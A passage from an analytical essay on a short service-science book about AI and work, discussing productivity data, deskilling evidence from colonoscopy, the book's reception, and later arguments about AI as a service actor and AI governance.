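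The book's hopes for productivity are also hard to confirm. Another of its opening quotations, from the investor Vijay Pande, is about "Baumol's cost disease". The economist William Baumol observed that teachers and nurses need pay rises to keep up with workers in industries where machines raise output, even if they teach or treat no more people than before. Schools and hospitals therefore become steadily more expensive. Pande believes AI can reverse this.

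If so, it should eventually show up in output per hour. US output per hour rose 2.1 per cent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the third quarter, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for businesses outside farming, but only 0.3 per cent for manufacturing. Most of the gain must have come from outside manufacturing, and service makes up most of the rest of the economy. But quarterly figures fluctuate, and these do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

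They do offer some evidence of who gained. Unit labour costs, what businesses pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent. Hourly pay therefore rose by about 2.9 per cent before inflation, more slowly than output per hour. Labour's share of income is the unit labour cost divided by the price of the output, so that share shrank unless prices fell at least as fast. Spohrer's slides suggest that higher productivity should make workers proportionally richer. One quarter proves little, but it shows that this does not happen automatically.

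### Concentration, exploitation and malicious use

Spohrer and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may go to a few. They report predictions that AI will speed up "winner-take-most" competition, in which one or two firms get nearly all of a market, and fears that businesses and nations with AI will exploit people. This might happen partly because, as Spohrer's 2022 post notes, large AI models need enormous amounts of data, energy, advanced technology and skilled labour, which few organisations can afford. A firm that already has many customers also collects more data, which it can use to improve its AI and attract still more customers.

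The authors hope that platforms will compete to treat workers well, but that depends on having several platforms. A translator who can choose among five can leave one that pays badly. If one platform wins most of the market, learning new skills will make the translator more productive but will not improve their bargaining position much.

Upskilling also does not remedy malicious use, because fraudsters can upskill too, for example by learning to write persuasive messages with AI. Spohrer names malicious use as one of the two big challenges on the way to AI that can negotiate for its owner.

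### Does AI weaken the skills it supports?

Spohrer's other big challenge is deskilling, which he describes as over-investing in the routine because AI makes life easier. The book's question about whether AI will be a bicycle or a car for the mind is about the same danger. Larson was already worried about deskilling in 2022. He complained that people confuse a Google search with learning and can no longer estimate an answer themselves, and he recommended starting a problem with a pencil and blank paper.

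Some evidence now comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

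This result fits the car comparison, and these were experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The result also doesn't measure how well the doctors did with the AI switched on. A clinic could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI found more growths overall and was always available, but it would need a plan in case the system failed.

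Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* warns that as AI takes over routine entry-level tasks, young workers may lose the experience they need to advance. A T-shaped professional's depth usually comes from years of such tasks. An employer that saves money by giving them all to AI may later struggle to find anyone able to check the AI's work.

### "We get the future we invest in"

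Spohrer calls this sentence the book's important message. By investment he means time and effort as well as money, so a student who learns to check an AI's answers and a company that builds a data centre are both investing. In 2023 he added "for better or worse". The sentence is a useful answer to people who talk about AI as if no one could control it. It also implies that the outcomes in the employment figures are not fixed.

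The slogan's "we" is a problem because it covers people and institutions that may want different futures, without specifying whose choice prevails. Spohrer and colleagues address individuals, businesses, universities and governments alike as responsible actors. In the firm with ten advisers, each adviser can decide to spend evenings learning to use AI, but the owner decides whether to use the extra capacity to serve more people or to cut five jobs, and customers decide whether there is enough work for all ten. Advisers who invest wisely may still lose their jobs because of someone else's investment.

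Irwin and Brown report a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, for the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling would rather keep everyone employed than compensate people for lost work, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. This would be an investment in service as the book defines it, but it requires a decision about taxes and public spending that individual upskilling cannot replace.

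Future generations will live with the results of these investments but have no say in what anyone invests in now. Spohrer came close to this problem in 2021, when he wrote that people must make the investments wisely, "ultimately, as judged by future generations", and called this a dilemma.

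## How was the book received, and what have its authors argued since?

The first public praise for the book came from people who already knew its authors. On 16 August 2022, ten days before the official publication date, the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals, or ISSIP (2022), issued a press release congratulating Spohrer, its co-founder and board director. Terri Griffith, then the society's president, called Spohrer "my favorite example of a T-shaped innovator" and praised the authors for introducing X+AI "as a target for our times".

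In their acknowledgements, Spohrer and colleagues thank Griffith, Clara Bassano and Shaun West for detailed comments that made parts of the manuscript simpler and clearer. Spohrer also edited the series and, with Haluk Demirkan, led ISSIP's partnership with the publisher, Business Expert Press, which helps the society's members publish books. It is normal for a society to celebrate a founder's book, but Griffith's statement is as much about Spohrer's career as about the book, and it doesn't assess the book's arguments.

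The authors wanted to reach busy, curious people "outside the service research community", but the press release mostly announced professional events where people could hear Spohrer, which were better places to meet colleagues than general readers. They included a conference in Japan on creating value, where Warg also spoke, and an engineering conference in Rome.

### The forum of October 2022

The National Academy of Engineering's online forum on 17 October 2022 also brought the book to a professional audience. In its post about the book, service-science.info promised a free digital copy to anyone who registered. It also asked registrants to answer four short questions about teaching students to think about complex systems and to tell two or three colleagues. According to the Academy's agenda, *Service Systems Engineering in the Era of Human-Centered AI* (2022), Spohrer helped to organise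 the forum, and he and Maglio each moderated a panel. West, who had commented on the manuscript, was on Spohrer's panel.

In opening remarks published as an edited transcript in the National Academy of Engineering's *Event Log* (2022), Maglio briefly mentions the book as "a simpler introduction to service science" and then turns the field's four principles into advice for engineers. He says they should design for human interaction, satisfy several stakeholders at once, define clear interfaces through which systems access resources, and build models that predict future value. A clinic's booking system designed this way would be easy for an anxious patient to use, suit the doctors and the insurer too, control who can open a medical record, and forecast next week's demand.

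Maglio also said that service science was turning out "less like the science of Newton, and more like the science of Darwin", which is a more modest ambition than finding laws of service.

Richard Larson answered that he didn't want to "throw Newton out just yet", because change in a service system also provokes reactions. He mainly warned that any engineering solution that relies on technology alone, AI included, will "with probability 1.0" run into problems, some of them fatal. His reason was that people's abilities, preferences and behaviour vary without limit, so designers can't anticipate every case. He said developers of driverless cars were making slow progress because they kept discovering rare situations.

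Larson therefore wanted systems that return control to people when an algorithm nears the limits of what it can handle. This works only if those people can still do the job. The Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI than they had before their clinics introduced it, which suggests that his safeguard may weaken with time.

Nicholas Donofrio, a retired IBM executive who gave the keynote, said that on 11 September 2001, financial institutions in New York believed they had backup systems because they used two carriers, but both carriers' switches stood side by side in the towers that collapsed. A clinic that used the same AI to read scans and check the readings would have a similar weakness.

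Kelly Lyons of the University of Toronto wanted data scientists to judge a model by how much it helps people rather than how accurately it predicts. Her test would suit the "better models" the book calls for. A clinic, for example, could predict missed appointments perfectly but help no one if it didn't offer patients times they could keep.

Larson, Donofrio and Lyons were talking about service systems in general, so their remarks bear on the book's subject but are not reviews of it.

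### Had service science won?

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had worked with the leaders of service science at IBM, also spoke at the forum and published his remarks on his blog that December. He recalled a 2016 conversation with analysts who were hearing much less about service science than they had five or ten years earlier. He told them that "the battle had been won", because its methods had become part of mainstream disciplines and of AI, cloud computing and design thinking. As an example, he quoted the book's statement that service is "quickly becoming the central concept of our time".

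That quotation is weak evidence because it shows only that the founders of a field consider it central. People would talk less about service science if other disciplines had absorbed it, but also if interest in it had faded. Spohrer sounded less certain two months later, when he said there was still a long way to go in making service science "a less nebulous topic" for industry, universities and government.

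Wladawsky-Berger, one of the book's friendliest readers, didn't fully adopt its way of thinking either. He favoured the management professor James Teboul's definition, which places service on the "front stage", where people deal with customers, and manufacturing on the "back stage". The book's authors want to replace this distinction. In service-dominant logic, the chemists in a drug factory provide a service too.

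### Reviews and citations

Web searches in December 2026 found no independent reviews, reader ratings or citation counts for the book. This may mean few people read it, but journals also have little reason to review a 58-page introduction to work they have already published.

These searches found no scholarly works citing the book except those its own authors wrote or co-wrote. Spohrer cited it in 2023 for its case for combining disciplines and for the range of subjects that service science draws on, from game theory to law. Vargo, Heiko Wieland and Melissa Akaka cite it once in their 2026 paper, for the general point that intelligent technology is becoming part of service exchange. They list it in their references under "Jim", Spohrer's first name, so a search by surname could miss it.

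Other researchers have written about the same subject without citing the book. *Human–AI resource relations in value cocreation in service ecosystems* (Kaartemo and Helkkula, 2024) sorts the ways people and AI work together into seven relations. In a "background" relation, an assistant books appointments while its user thinks about something else. In a "hermeneutic" relation, a person has to interpret what the AI reports, as with a thermometer. In a "cyborg" relation, an implant regulates a patient's heart. The book's X+AI notation does not distinguish between these relations, although a patient can ignore a reminder more easily than an implant.

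*Conceptualizing hybrid intelligent service ecosystems* (Bartelheimer, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studies how people deliberately divide tasks between humans and AI according to the strengths of each. It cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI together classified things better than either did alone, but only when the AI could hand tasks to the person. If that holds more widely, the results of giving every worker an AI will also depend on who can delegate to whom.

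Both papers rely on earlier research by Maglio, Spohrer and Vargo, so specialists read these authors. They probably skip the book because it summarises that research for beginners, and scholars prefer to cite the original work.

### Warg and Spohrer in 2023

In *Service innovation roadmaps as benchmarks for organizational learning* (2023), Warg and several colleagues, at least one from the insurer SIGNAL IDUNA, applied Spohrer's roadmaps to organisations. They start from the idea that people, organisations and regional governments face very different tasks but all have to become "better future versions of themselves". They thought earlier discussion had focused too much on technology, and wanted roadmaps to cover other matters too. A clinic planning to buy a scan-reading program, for instance, would also have to plan how its doctors' duties will change.

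Their method is "theory adaptation", which means revising an existing theory with ideas from elsewhere. It can improve a proposal but cannot test it.

In his talk that February, Spohrer's main lesson from the book was that "real-world problems do not respect discipline boundaries". He discussed the book alongside designer Don Norman's *Design for a Better World*, and argued that what is best for each person rarely adds up to what is best for humanity. A patient who insists on antibiotics for a virus is a good example.

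Spohrer also widened the definition of service so that the "other" who benefits could be one's future self or a future generation. This extends the theory to people not yet born, but it fits poorly with value cocreation, because they can't accept a proposal or help carry it out.

He hoped that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would one day translate between academic disciplines as they already do between Chinese and English. He was most impressed that they could write from a particular point of view. A hospital planner could ask one to describe the harms of a new building as a nurse, an engineer or a neighbour might see them. The answer might reveal a concern the planner had overlooked, but it can't replace asking the people themselves.

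### Vargo's case that AI is more than a tool

Spohrer still called AI a tool in 2023, although he noted that it has the potential to improve itself. In their 2026 article in the *Journal of Service Research*, Vargo, Wieland and Akaka reject the idea that it is an external tool. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Marketing and service researchers usually treat AI as a property of machines that imitate human abilities.
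2. Definitions of intelligence, whether human or artificial, keep returning to adaptation, meaning how well something adjusts to its surroundings. Researchers therefore can't understand intelligence apart from those surroundings.
3. Adaptation doesn't require a brain or a computer. Plant roots adjust their growth to reach water they will need later, and ant colonies respond to challenges as a group.
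4. Most studies of collective intelligence assume that the members exist first and then interact. Vargo and his co-authors think that the members' abilities form within their relations, a view they take from the theorist Karen Barad.
5. Intelligence is therefore a capacity of a whole service ecosystem, a largely self-adjusting network of actors who share rules and exchange service. AI is a "co-constituted service actor", which means that its relations with people and other technology make it what it is.

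For example, a program that reads chest scans depends on computer chips, on old scans and the doctors who labelled them, and on a doctor who acts on the result. That doctor changes too, perhaps by learning to look first where the program points. Vargo, Wieland and Akaka accept that the program needs algorithms and computing power, but they would say that the ability to find tumours belongs to all these people and technologies together.

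They are right that performance depends on the setting, and the Polish study suggests that an AI can change what doctors do even when it is switched off. The last step of their argument is harder to accept, because a hospital can install a program developed elsewhere and get much of the same performance. This suggests that some of the ability is in the program itself.

The three authors also apply their theory to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the human brain. They regard it more as something technological societies already have than as a future property of machines, and they suggest the growth of world output as one of the best measures of it. But output doesn't measure whether people can keep control of a particular AI, which is the worry they set out to address.

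### Governance and the doubts about legislation

Vargo, Wieland and Akaka extend the argument to governance. They treat a change in technology as a change in institutions, because any technology comes with rules and habits about its use. In their view, AI governance arises from dealings among developers, platforms, users and markets, with law as one part of it. For example, a market can shut out a firm that breaks the market's norms.

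They call top-down control important but often exaggerated. Because service ecosystems are unpredictable, they write, "prescriptive legislation based on foresight may be inherently flawed". They favor wide consultation, real-time monitoring, better training for policymakers, and regulations that governments can update quickly, rather than a moratorium on AI.

Their doubts are most convincing for detailed rules about products that no one has built yet. They matter less for liability, because lawmakers can make developers pay for defective diagnostic programs without predicting the defects. Unpredictability can also be a reason to slow down, since people who cannot foresee a harm may want more time to notice it. A regulator can update rules quickly only if a legislature has given it that power.

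Others give law a larger role. Vargo and his co-authors themselves cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2021 that law should replace self-regulation in the digital industry, "the sooner, the better". Bartelheimer and colleagues describe how Meta withheld some AI products from the European Union as legislators there moved to regulate AI, so top-down law changed which resources millions of people could use.

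### Who is to blame in an ecosystem?

If an ability belongs to a whole arrangement, its failures do too. Suppose a program misses a tumour. The doctor trusted it, the clinic allowed too little time for each scan, and the developer had trained it on few patients like this one. Knowing that all of these together caused the error will help the clinic prevent the next one. But the patient needs to know who will pay, and each party can blame the others.

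Kaartemo and Helkkula, who hold a similar view of AI, acknowledge the difficulty. They name accountability among the ethical issues and leave open how to update legislation as the boundary between humans and AI blurs.

Vargo, Wieland and Akaka could reply that their theory explains how an error came about and leaves the law to decide who is liable. An accident investigator can likewise find a dozen causes, and a court can still hold one company liable. They already hold that researchers should explain how AI works in service before prescribing what to do about it. They also say that markets help to distribute responsibilities, and they call on companies to accept responsibility for the digital technology they use. Calling AI an "actor" does not make it liable, because service-dominant logic uses the word for anyone or anything that takes part in an exchange.

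This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an explanation, but answering the patient's question still requires the book's older idea of a responsible actor, who makes a promise and is accountable for it. The three authors also depart from their own advice about the order of work, because they argue against a moratorium before anyone has studied the six propositions at the centre of their research programme.

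Bartelheimer and colleagues treat the division of work between people and AI as something people choose, which makes responsibility easier to trace. If a clinic's manager decided to let a program clear scans that no doctor had seen, the manager can answer for that decision, even if no one can explain why the program missed a tumour.
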